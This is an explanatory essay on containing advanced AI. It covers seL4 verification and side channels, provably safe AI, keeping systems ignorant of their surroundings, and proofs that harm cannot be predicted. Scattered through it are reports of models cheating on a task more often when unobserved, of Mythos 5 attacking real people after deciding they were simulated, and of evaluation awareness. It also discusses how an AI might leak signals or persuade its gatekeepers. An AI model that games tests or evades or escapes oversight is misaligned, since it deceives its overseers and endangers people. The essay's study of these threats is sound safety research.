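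A later group in Sydney proposed a general remedy called time protection. The operating system divides the larger caches among the partitions. It cannot divide the smaller ones inside the processor, so it resets them whenever it switches between partitions. It then waits until a fixed time before it continues, because the length of the reset could itself carry information. When the group tested this on common x86 and Arm processors, it found some internal state that no instruction could reset. Another team then gave an open-source RISC-V processor an instruction that performs the reset and the wait. The instruction increased the chip's area by 0.4% and, in tests, closed every known channel of this kind on that processor.

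Buckley and colleagues took the first steps towards a proof. Chip makers do not publish exactly how their processors order and store data, so no one can calculate the precise timing of a program. The team instead worked with the set of all memory addresses that a program might access. They proved that if this set always stays inside the program's own partition, and the hardware meets stated requirements, then no information leaks through the timing effects in their model. The proof assumes a single processor core and partitions that do not communicate.

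They still had to connect this result to the existing seL4 proofs, which are well over a million lines long. Sison (2026) reported in September, in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, that the original plan had left more than 685 breakages in those proofs, even after the team had repaired others. The team has since chosen an approach that disrupts the existing proofs less, and the new proof is in progress. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that it will apply only to processors with the right features, and that mainstream processors lack at least some of these.

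Timing is harder to control when partitions are allowed to communicate. Suppose one partition may send data to another through shared memory, but nothing may flow back. Reading the data changes the cache, and the sender can detect the change. The kernel can prevent this by copying the data between separate areas of memory, which adds roughly 19 to 34% overhead per page. In a container, the backward flow matters whichever way the link runs. If the AI is only supposed to receive questions, it could send a signal out by reading them, and if it is only supposed to send answers, the people reading them could send a signal in.

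Other channels, such as heat, sound and radio waves, involve no software. Buckley and colleagues leave these physical channels out of scope because exploiting them generally requires somebody to be nearby. That exclusion may be too broad. *Side Channels Are Common* (Schneier, 2024) describes a study in which the built-in microphones of ordinary PCs picked up electrical leakage from the computer's own work. The signal survived compression in internet voice calls, and the researchers used it to recover a secret key from the other party's machine. One reader of Schneier's post suspected that this would work only in a laboratory. But a superintelligence might be better than the researchers at producing such a signal deliberately, and a container with no microphone nearby would be safer either way.

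Shielding, filtered power and distance all weaken physical signals, and engineers can measure how much remains. But these measurements have a margin of error and depend on the instruments used, and no theorem extends them to signals that nobody thought to measure. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that a proof will always rest on some assumptions about the physical world, which people have to check by other means.

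A proof can also establish the wrong property. Sison notes that developers who read seL4's manual would expect more of its system calls than anyone has yet proved. The code matches its formal specification, but the team is still proving that the specification satisfies the manual's English description.

### Provably safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to extend this method from kernels to AI systems and the devices they control. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AGI. Even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem or do what the laws of physics forbid. They therefore proposed that powerful programs carry proofs that they meet human specifications, and that hardware run only programs with valid proofs. The AI could write both the program and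 the proof. People would need to trust only the specification, the hardware and a small program that checks proofs. For trained networks, they hoped AI tools could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a computer can verify.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a broader framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a bound on probability where certainty isn't possible. The British research agency ARIA took up the idea in 2024, budgeting £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI.

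The seL4 proof is a small special case of this framework. Its world model is the formal description of a computer, its specification is the rule about information flow, and its verifier is the proof-checking program Isabelle. The case is unusually favourable because people designed the computer to behave in a few regular ways. An AI that advises on medicine would need a world model that included the human body.

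Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (LessWrong, 2024) that because proofs are about symbols, a strong proof can cover only an approximation of the physical world. For the most serious threats, that approximation would have to be extremely detailed. Proving that a machine for making DNA could never produce anything harmful, for example, would require predicting what any DNA sequence does inside a person. Even a good model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions. A proof supplied with a physical device is also not enough on its own, because someone has to keep inspecting the device to check that it still matches the description in the proof.

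Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be exact. Buckley and colleagues could not predict what a processor would do, so they proved a property that covers everything it might do. Such a cautious model overestimates the danger and rules out some harmless designs, but its guarantee holds if reality stays within the model's bounds. Engineers can also choose systems whose behavior is easy to bound. Nobody can model all the consequences of a DNA sequence, but it may be possible to show that a machine will make only sequences from an approved list.

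This reply works much better for containment than for advice. A specification for a container describes a machine that people built, for example by requiring that information leave only through one cable, while a specification for safe advice has to cover what happens after people act on it. Some supporters would let out only answers that come with a proof, and would limit the choice among acceptable answers so that an AI could hide perhaps two bits a day in them. That is about 91 characters a year, a far tighter limit than the tenth of a bit per second above. This approach would suit some mathematical and engineering problems, where a specification can settle almost every detail of the answer.

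Dickson's demand for inspection is harder to meet. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested hardware that detects tampering and destroys its cryptographic keys, so that it stops working once altered. This makes inspection less urgent, but the sensors are also physical devices, and a model of how they work might be wrong. The design also assumes that nobody can break the cryptography. That assumption looks less safe since Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some widely used algorithms in December 2026.

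### When AI writes the proofs

For most of its history, formal verification was too expensive for anything much larger than seL4. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November. In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* reported that the company's agents had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and formalizing it exposed errors, most of them minor.

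Proofs about software have many more tedious cases and fewer deep ideas, but it looks as though agents could do much of the work, such as repairing breakages like those that held up the work on time protection. Somebody has to repair the proof each time engineers change a verified program, and this has been a reason to keep verified software small and unchanged. If agents can make the repairs in days, a container's builders could verify more of the container, such as the start-up code and the drivers, and keep the proof current as the design changes.

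The builders would need to trust only the checker, not the agents that wrote the proof. Isabelle passes every step through a small core of code, and people can also run the finished proof through independently written checkers. Murray and colleagues considered errors in the proof not to be a problem in practice, which was reasonable when people were writing it. An AI that wanted a false proof accepted would have a motive to look for a bug in the core, so independent checkers would matter more.

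Faster proving does not supply the missing facts about hardware. Agents cannot use a processor's published description to deduce undocumented details of how it handles data. Somebody has to test the chip, persuade the manufacturer to disclose the details, or build a new chip with the reset that time protection needs. Somebody also has to measure what leaks through the walls and the power supply.

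Writing the specification also remains difficult. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for centuries before anyone proved it. The specification behind seL4's information-flow proof took 4,970 lines, even though the kernel does very little. AI can help draft such a document and search it for mistakes, but a checker will accept a valid proof even if the specification is incomplete. People would still have to notice what was missing, as they noticed that seL4's model had no clock.

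## Keeping the system ignorant of the outside world

Even if a system's containment has been perfectly verified, a person outside still reads its output. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out what to write to get that person to release it. Even if it could not write to anyone, it could learn about its observers from human texts and then behave inside its own world in a way that would lead them to let it out. He therefore required the seal to block information in both directions.

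A designed world can never keep out all information about the outside, because it reflects the people who designed it. Builders can remove quirks and signs that the world was designed, but a superintelligence might find hints they had overlooked. It might also act on the mere possibility that somebody was watching. Chalmers therefore expected the method to fail against a superintelligence, but thought it could allow a period of safe observation with less capable systems.

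### What a program can learn from inside a computation

David Dalrymple, later one of the proponents of guaranteed safe AI, argued in *Side-channels* (2022) that it is much easier to stop information leaking into a system than leaking out. Someone outside a computer who wants to know what it is doing can measure any physical effect it produces, using instruments such as a microphone, an accurate clock or a magnetic sensor. A program inside the computer has no instruments and receives only the numbers that the computation gives it.

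The argument runs as follows:

1. A deterministic computation goes through the same steps, with the same results, whenever it starts from the same input.
2. If a machine carries out those steps correctly, the results do not depend on where the machine is, who built it or what is happening around it.
3. An AI inside the computation consists entirely of those steps and results, so it is in exactly the same state in any two surroundings that supply the same input.
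4. Its state therefore contains no information about its surroundings beyond what the input contains.

In symbols, let *x* be the input, *s* the AI's complete internal state and *E* any fact about the outside world. Then

*P*(*E* | *x*, *s*) = *P*(*E* | *x*).

Someone who already knew the AI's input would learn nothing more about the outside world by examining its state, and the AI can't learn more either. This is noninterference with the roles swapped, so the outside world is High and the AI is Low. As with the kernel proofs, this holds however capable the AI is, and nobody needs to understand its learned program. But the builders need complete knowledge of the enclosure, including everything they feed into it.

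Dalrymple allowed one possible exception. The AI might infer that whoever is running it has at least enough computing power to do so. Even that is uncertain, because they might have found a shortcut the AI does not know about.

The inputs must reveal nothing particular about our world. Dalrymple's test is whether the same inputs would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds with silicon-based bodies had built the AI and atoms followed Bohr's early, incorrect model. Nothing nondeterministic must reach the program either, so it has no clock, no network and no source of random numbers, and the computer's memory corrects its own errors.

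Dalrymple's best example is a program that learns Go by playing against itself. It trains only on games it generates from the rules, and no number of games will teach it virology. The rules may carry a little information about the outside world, since somebody chose the 19-by-19 board, but another species, such as octopuses, could have chosen the same one. A riskier and more useful example is a program that learns engineering in a simulator, where objects of random shapes obey Newton's laws. Dalrymple limited his claim to AI built for a specific task, and wrote that neither condition holds by default.

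### Real machines

Commenters on the post looked for ways a program might learn about the real computer running it, and one pointed to arithmetic. Computers usually store fractions with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the answer. In the most common format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. If a machine splits a long sum among eight processors, the rounding errors show how it divided the work. A program could use such clues to guess what hardware it was running on, and perhaps what weaknesses that hardware had.

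Dalrymple replied that binary numbers are a natural choice, which builders in other universes would probably make too. He would have worried more about the ten-digit decimal numbers of some early computers, and he proposed filtering out features that differ between manufacturers. His critic answered that each further choice, such as how many digits to keep or how to treat very small numbers, gives the AI a few more bits of information, and that nobody knows how many it needs.

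These choices are clues, as the critic says, but they do not refute the argument. The rules of arithmetic are part of the function, so an AI that learns them has learned something the builders gave it. The number format is in effect another input, so builders have to apply the octopus test to it as well.

Another commenter worried more about processor flaws, which have allowed sandboxed programs to read data from outside their sandboxes. Dalrymple answered that such attacks depend on clocks or other nondeterministic services. The commenter found this circular, because it assumes the builders have removed all nondeterminism, and a program might turn any irregularity they missed into a makeshift clock.

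Blockchain contracts provide some evidence that engineers can achieve determinism. These are programs that many computers run separately, and every computer must get the same result, so their designers have already had to remove nondeterminism. Making the training of a large AI deterministic is harder, because thousands of processors work at once and may finish in a different order each time. Dalrymple thought a laboratory could enforce a fixed order without a noticeable loss of speed, although some processors would sometimes have to wait for others.

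Builders can also test for inward leaks by running the same computation on two different machines in different places, a method that does not work for outward leaks. Every internal value should match, and a mismatch means that something has got in. The test would miss anything that affected both machines in the same way, so it works best when they have as little in common as possible.

That leaves errors in the hardware, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. Dalrymple cited a US government study of large computing clusters that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and estimated that training GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults in one training run is then between

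0.2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> × 1 × 10<sup>6</sup> = 0.0002 and 20 × 10<sup>−9</sup> × 3 × 10<sup>6</sup> = 0.06.

At the low rate, about one run in 5,000 would have a fault, and at the high rate about one in 17. A run a hundred times as long would average between 0.02 and 6 faults. These figures cover only accidental memory faults and exclude processor faults and any faults that a program might find a way to provoke.

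Dalrymple added that the few bits an AI might receive this way would be close to random. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022) puts the probability of learning anything from them at zero, on the ground that nobody can learn from pure noise. Zero is too strong, because faults are not pure noise. They are more common at high altitude and in hot machines, for example. But an AI would need to see far more than half a dozen faults to detect such a pattern. Dalrymple accepted that engineering is never free of faults, but was still prepared to "bet the farm" that a task-specific AI could not learn virology this way.

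### How much a little data reveals

If a few clues do get in, their importance depends on how much the system can infer from them. Yudkowsky wrote a short story in 2008, *That Alien Message*, to argue that people greatly underestimate this. In the story, stars all over the sky begin to change in brightness, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. Over about seven weeks they deliver 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which form one picture of another universe. The people of Earth, who are much cleverer on average than real people, study it for ten years before the next picture arrives. From a handful of pictures they work out most of that universe's physics and conclude that their own world is a simulation. When the slow-witted beings who run the simulation finally make contact, the humans hide their intelligence and persuade the aliens to give them internet access. They take over three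 days after the first conversation, in the aliens' time.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

He did accept that one bit can, on average, rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But repeated halving works quickly, and 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. He also accepted, as Dalrymple does, that a bit carries no information about facts it isn't correlated with. The danger in the story comes from the input, which is pictures of the aliens' own world. The story therefore doesn't refute the determinism argument, but it suggests that builders who relax the first condition even slightly may reveal far more than they expect.

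titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 that no amount of intelligence can make up for unsuitable observations. Two apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video they fall side by side and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Astronomers needed centuries of precise measurements of Mercury's orbit to find the discrepancy that general relativity explains. To illustrate the point, titotal invited readers to deduce relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated. The software that made them contained no relativity to find.

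titotal was arguing against the idea that the machine would rate these theories as likely, whereas Yudkowsky had claimed only that it would consider general relativity as one hypothesis among others. For a container, the weaker claim may be enough to cause trouble. A system does not need to establish the laws of physics before it tries something on a possible audience, as Chalmers feared, although without evidence about that audience it would be choosing blindly from a vast number of possible messages. titotal also noted that nobody would keep a real AGI as short of data as the one in the example.

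Even a video of a falling rock can reveal something about humans, because the camera was designed for human eyes. An ordinary webcam records three colours because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and it records enough frames per second to look smooth to a human viewer. An early commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias overlooked the camera when suggesting that such a video would reveal nothing about human psychology, since aliens of any kind might have filmed it. To keep a system ignorant, builders need to know everything that the system's inputs correlate with, and people tend not to notice how their own senses have shaped those inputs.

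### Raising an AI in a simulated world

Jacob Cannell proposed a less strict kind of ignorance in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox is a simulated world, cut off from ours, in which AI agents grow up among other agents while human judges watch. The agents know nothing of computers or simulations. Their world has magic instead of technology, so that the judges can see how inventive the agents are and what they do with dangerous powers. In one scenario, the winning agent must choose between ruling the world forever and giving up its life to bring back everyone else. The judges want to know which designs produce agents that make the generous choice.

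Cannell thought that these agents would be even less likely than we are to discover that they live in a simulation, because they would lack the necessary concepts. He argued that what a mind can do depends mostly on what it has learned. If Einstein had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Plato, and more likely a farmer. Chalmers had written that if one process simulates the world's physics and another runs the minds, as in many video games, agents who examine their own bodies will find no brain there, which makes it harder for them to improve themselves.

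Unlike Dalrymple's argument, Cannell's depends on knowing the limits of the system's abilities. He conceded that a superintelligence with enormous computing power might work out roughly what the outside world is like from a single short lifetime of experience. He expected this to take about as much computing as a whole civilization, which the operators would notice. He also advised against holding a moderately superhuman AI that had read much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation. He proposed his method for testing AI of about human level. The method also requires some knowledge of the learned program, because the judges are supposed to inspect the agents' thoughts as well as their behaviour.

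Steven Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022) calls such tests an excellent idea, but only as an extra layer of protection. Byrnes argues that the ignorance that contains the agent also makes the test less informative. An agent that has never heard of computers may behave well in the simulation, while the same training in our world produces one that does not. Cannell replied that people born in the year 2000 are not much less moral than people born in the year 0, and that a sound alignment method should survive a change of that size. Byrnes thought that learning about computation was a more dangerous change for an AI, and risky to test inside a simbox. His argument seems stronger, because learning about computers does not show humans a way out of the world, or a way to copy and rewrite their own minds, as it might for an AI.

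Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) finds the same conflict between realism and security in the size of the simulated world. A village of agents might be enough to expose a psychopath, but not to show how an AI treats outsiders. A world with few resources might make the AI less ambitious than it would be in ours. In a world that appears to have vast resources, the AI might try to build a planet-sized computer, and it could learn from the failure that its world is not what it seems. The reviewer guessed that the simulation would shut down first, and was fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if this were their top priority, but less so if security had to compete with other goals.

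The simbox also fails Dalrymple's octopus test, by design. Cannell wants agents that learn to care about others much as people do, so their companions have to resemble people. He suggests that language models could fill in the world's details from stories by human authors, and that human players might help raise the first agents. Everything the villagers said would then carry traces of human writing. A human-level agent might infer nothing from these traces, but a superintelligence would have years of conversation in which to study them.

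### Systems that have read about us

Current language models fail the first condition because they learn from text that people wrote about people, computers and AI. *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how such a model might work out from its training text that it is a model, which company trained it and roughly what data that company used. Making the computation deterministic would not help, because all the information the model needs is already in the input.

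Models increasingly apply this knowledge to their immediate situation. In another FAR.AI talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker recalls an early model that said it might be in a test in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. OpenAI's o3 did so much more often, and some of the training meant to align it at least doubled the rate. *Import AI 415* (Clark, 2025) reported that by June 2025 models could often tell a test from real use, though less well than people could.

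A model's suspicion that it is being tested also seems to affect its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about how the choices changed.

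*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured one such change. A related model, Claude Fable 5.2, was given a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task, but this pattern would make observation in a sealed world misleading. Cannell had foreseen a version of the problem. He worried less about agents breaking out than about agents inventing a religion with a final judgment, because they would then behave well for the sake of the reward.

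Since builders cannot easily make such models ignorant, some researchers have suggested making them unsure whether they are in a simulation. They would release an AI from a small simulation into a larger one several times, so that it would suspect that the real world was another test and hold back. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea in *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI has many ways to tell that it is not in a simulation.

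Doubt about whether the world is real can also make a system more dangerous. During an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A system with such doubts may hold back in case someone is watching, or may stop taking care because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

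### Work for an ignorant system

A system that met both of Dalrymple's conditions could not give medical advice, because a question about a drug contains facts about human bodies and the chemistry of our world. The same goes for economics, law and most engineering.

Mathematics looks more promising. A system could start from axioms and rules of inference, set itself problems and check its own proofs, much as a Go program plays against itself. Nobody knows how far this would go. The agents that wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 ran on a language model, so their success does not show that a system could do the same without human text. The system might also discover the theory of computation and conclude that it is a program. Cannell's scheme depends on preventing that discovery, but Dalrymple's does not, because the system still could not find out who was running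 it.

People might try to get practical help by stripping a problem down to numbers. Suppose an airline wants the shortest route that visits 1,000 cities, and sends the system only a table of distances, with no names. The distances fit together only on a sphere of one particular size, so the system can infer that the places lie on a globe and how large its radius is relative to those distances. It might also guess at coastlines from the way the places cluster. The airline could add false cities or distort the distances, but that would make the answer less useful.

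The choice of problem is also an input. If the operators pick one problem a day from a list of 1,000, each choice can carry about 10 bits, which adds up to about 3,600 bits a year. If they choose after reading the previous answer, some of those bits describe how people react to the system's answers, which is the knowledge Chalmers most wanted to keep from it. The operators could avoid this by fixing the list and its order before they switch the system on, but they could not then ask follow-up questions.

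## The proof that no program can judge every program

The enclosures described so far restrict what enters and leaves them. A more convenient container would let an AI act freely and stop it only when it was about to do harm, which would require a program that can predict harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no program can do this for every AI. They concluded that "total containment is, in principle, impossible", and the Max Planck Society publicized that conclusion in a press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof is sound, but it supports a much weaker conclusion.

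### Programs that never stop

It is easy to tell that a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 will stop, and that one that keeps counting forever will not. Other programs are much harder to judge. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. A short program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds an exception. Every line is easy to understand, but nobody knows whether the program would ever stop, because it stops only if the conjecture is false. People have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

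The halting problem asks for a single program that settles all such cases. Given any program and any input, it must determine correctly whether the program would eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists, and Alonzo Church reached the same result independently. The proof supposes that somebody has written one, called Halts, and uses it to build another program, called Contrary:

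1. Contrary takes the text of a program *P* and uses Halts to find out whether *P* would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
3. Somebody now gives Contrary its own text. If Halts predicts that Contrary will stop, it runs forever, and if Halts predicts that it will run forever, it stops.

Halts is wrong either way, so a program that always answers correctly cannot exist. The question can still be settled for many individual programs. Anyone can see that a program has stopped, and mathematicians can often prove that one never will, but no single method works for every program.

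In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to almost any property of what a program computes. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program doubles the number it receives. To find out whether a program *T* stops on an input *I*, someone could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles numbers if *T* stops and never produces an answer if *T* runs forever, so the checker would solve the halting problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the general version of this proof, which works for any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

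Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly, as if it covered every such property of a program. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length. This difference is useful to anyone building a container, because although no checker can always tell whether a program will ever open a network connection, a checker can easily tell whether the program contains an instruction for opening one if the programming language is simple enough.

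### From stopping to harm

The proof of Alfonseca and colleagues turns a predictor of harm into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Harm(*R*, *D*) takes a program *R* and its input *D*. It returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. It must always finish, and it must not cause harm itself, so the paper has it simulate *R* in isolation.
2. Control(*R*, *D*) is the container. It disables *R* if Harm(*R*, *D*) returns TRUE, and lets *R* run if it returns FALSE.
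3. HaltHarm(*T*, *I*) is a program that anyone could write. It runs a program *T* on an input *I*, and then runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.
4. Running *T* cannot hurt anyone, because *T* only reads and writes symbols in its own memory. HaltHarm therefore does harm if *T* stops on *I*, and does none if *T* runs forever.
5. It follows that Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) returns TRUE exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
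6. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist, and Control cannot work without it.

For example, if *T* searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, Harm would have to settle the conjecture to return an answer.

The argument so far concerns arbitrary programs, whereas a superintelligence would be one program. The paper connects the two through its Assumption 2, that a superintelligence's program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program supplied to it. Its input, the state of the world, includes everything that such a machine could run. Its programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans. A superintelligence could then run any *T* before doing harm, so predicting its behaviour would be as hard as predicting *T*.

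Under this assumption, the question can be undecidable even when everyone knows *R*. The Python interpreter is an example. Its source code is public and thousands of people have studied it, but no method can predict, for every Python program, whether the interpreter will delete a file. Someone who answers the theorem by saying that the AI's design is known must therefore add that the AI will not run whatever program the world supplies, or that it cannot perform the harmful operation.

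### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied the month after the paper appeared with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers study particular programs and can write them to be easy to check. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and people have verified much larger programs, such as the seL4 kernel.

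CSER also argued that a system able to run any program need not run arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program by hand, but people choose the calculations that help them. Designers could similarly build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. CSER conceded that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice, and called their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

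Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligence would have powerful sensors, take in the state of the world, and be written in a language that can express any computation. They thought it would need these capabilities to help people with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

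The seL4 proof contradicts part of this answer. The kernel is written in C, a general-purpose language, and the proof covers any sequence of requests, so neither a general language nor unrestricted input rules out a proof. An AI that studies epidemics has to read many kinds of data, but it does not have to run that data as programs. The answer is stronger on usefulness, because much of the value of AI agents in 2026 comes from the code they write and run. An AI that could run only programs from an approved list would be less helpful. Harm is also much harder to specify than the behaviour of a kernel, but that would be true even if the halting problem had a solution.

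Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but accepts that some programs are easy cases, such as an unchanging tic-tac-toe program, which anyone can verify from its source code. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled it would also control any system that is easier to control. This is a reasonable standard for a method meant to cover all AI, but it is less relevant to builders who can choose which machine to build, if an easier one would meet their needs.

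### Busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a contest between very small programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table of rules. The rule it applies at each step depends on the symbol it is reading and which of a fixed number of states it is in. The busy beaver for a given number of states is the machine that does the most before stopping, starting from a blank tape. To identify it, people have to determine whether each machine with that many states ever stops.

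When the paper appeared, people had solved the contest only for machines with up to four states. The best known five-state machine stopped after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. The paper argued that if people could not fully analyze machines this small, a superintelligence must be even harder to analyze.

In the spring of 2024 an online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, settled the five-state case. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which a computer has checked. In 1990 a leading researcher in the field had predicted that nobody would ever prove the result. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but after removing duplicates and rules that a machine never reaches, the collaboration had 181,385,789 to examine. It wrote programs that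 each settled a large family of machines. Thirteen machines that none of these programs could settle needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by simply running the machine.

Anyone can now solve the halting problem for a five-state machine on a blank tape by running it. If it has not stopped after 47,176,870 steps, it never will. The general problem remains undecidable, because no program can calculate this limit for every number of states. As Alfonseca and colleagues explain, people can still find the limit for a given number of states. The methods they need must grow more complex without bound as the machines get larger.

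The six-state contest may already be too hard to solve. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, 608 machines remained unsettled on 30 October 2026, despite increasing help from AI. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives a sequence beginning 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. It stops if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A statistical argument indicates that this is extremely unlikely, but nobody can prove that it never happens. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever solve the six-state contest, though they acknowledge the poor record of such predictions.

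The contest exaggerates the difficulty for builders, because it requires people to work out whether each machine of a given size stops, while builders need to do this for only one machine, which they can choose. But it also shows that knowing a machine's complete design may not be enough to tell whether it stops. Somebody has built a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Its full design is a table with 50 entries, and nobody knows whether it stops. Another machine, with 748 states, stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but no proof from them can establish this.

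### What a container does not have to predict

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. A sealed vault does not fit this definition, because it blocks harmless actions too. The theorem does not apply to the vault, which never has to predict anything. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) also disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' use of Rice's theorem, and concludes that deciding whether a machine is contained is not necessarily impossible. Containment is not a property of the program alone, since the same program might be contained in a vault and uncontained on an office network.

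The proof depends on isolation. *T* cannot hurt anyone because, in the paper's words, "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". *Harm* also has to simulate a superintelligence without any effect outside the simulation, and anyone who could do that would already have a container. The authors considered complete isolation but thought it would mean giving up the benefits of the AI. Their theorem therefore rules out a container that blocks everything harmful and nothing harmless, but not one that blocks some harmless things as well.

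The proof also requires HarmHumans() to be available, but a container is meant to remove such operations. In the locked room with a keyboard and a screen, the AI has no instruction that harms anyone directly. The nearest equivalent to HaltHarm would run *T* and then display a dangerous message. The gatekeeper does not need to predict whether that message will ever appear, because he can wait until it does and then decide what to do with it. He may misjudge it or be deceived by it, but that would be due to his limited understanding rather than the halting problem.

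Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, said in the Max Planck Society's press release that if the containment program gave no output, people would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped the AI. This matters less if the AI stays off until the program approves it, because a check that never finishes then prevents people from using the AI but does not release it.

### Rejecting whatever has no proof

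The same idea applies to programs that an AI writes. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper program that examines such code before it runs. The gatekeeper checks for one forbidden operation, which he describes as a specified event, not a model of harm. It can confirm every violation by running the code until the violation happens, but no method can confirm every safe program, because a program that has behaved well so far might still break the rule later.

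A gatekeeper can nevertheless avoid approving any unsafe program by rejecting everything it cannot prove safe, but it must then also reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a safe but rejected program for any gatekeeper of this kind. The program searches for a valid certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. No such certificate exists, because finding it would make the program unsafe, and the gatekeeper never approves unsafe code. The program therefore searches forever and never does anything forbidden, so it is safe, but the gatekeeper cannot approve it. It is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's code.

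Engineers already accept that a checker will reject some safe programs. The Linux kernel, for instance, loads certain extensions only if a checker can prove them safe. How much useful code is lost depends on how good the checker is. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, the crudest rule rejected any program that contained the forbidden operation, even in a part that never runs. It accepted 71.9% of the safe programs among the smallest models he tested, but only 47.3% among slightly larger ones. More careful methods settled 98.2% of 483,641 very short programs without a mistake.

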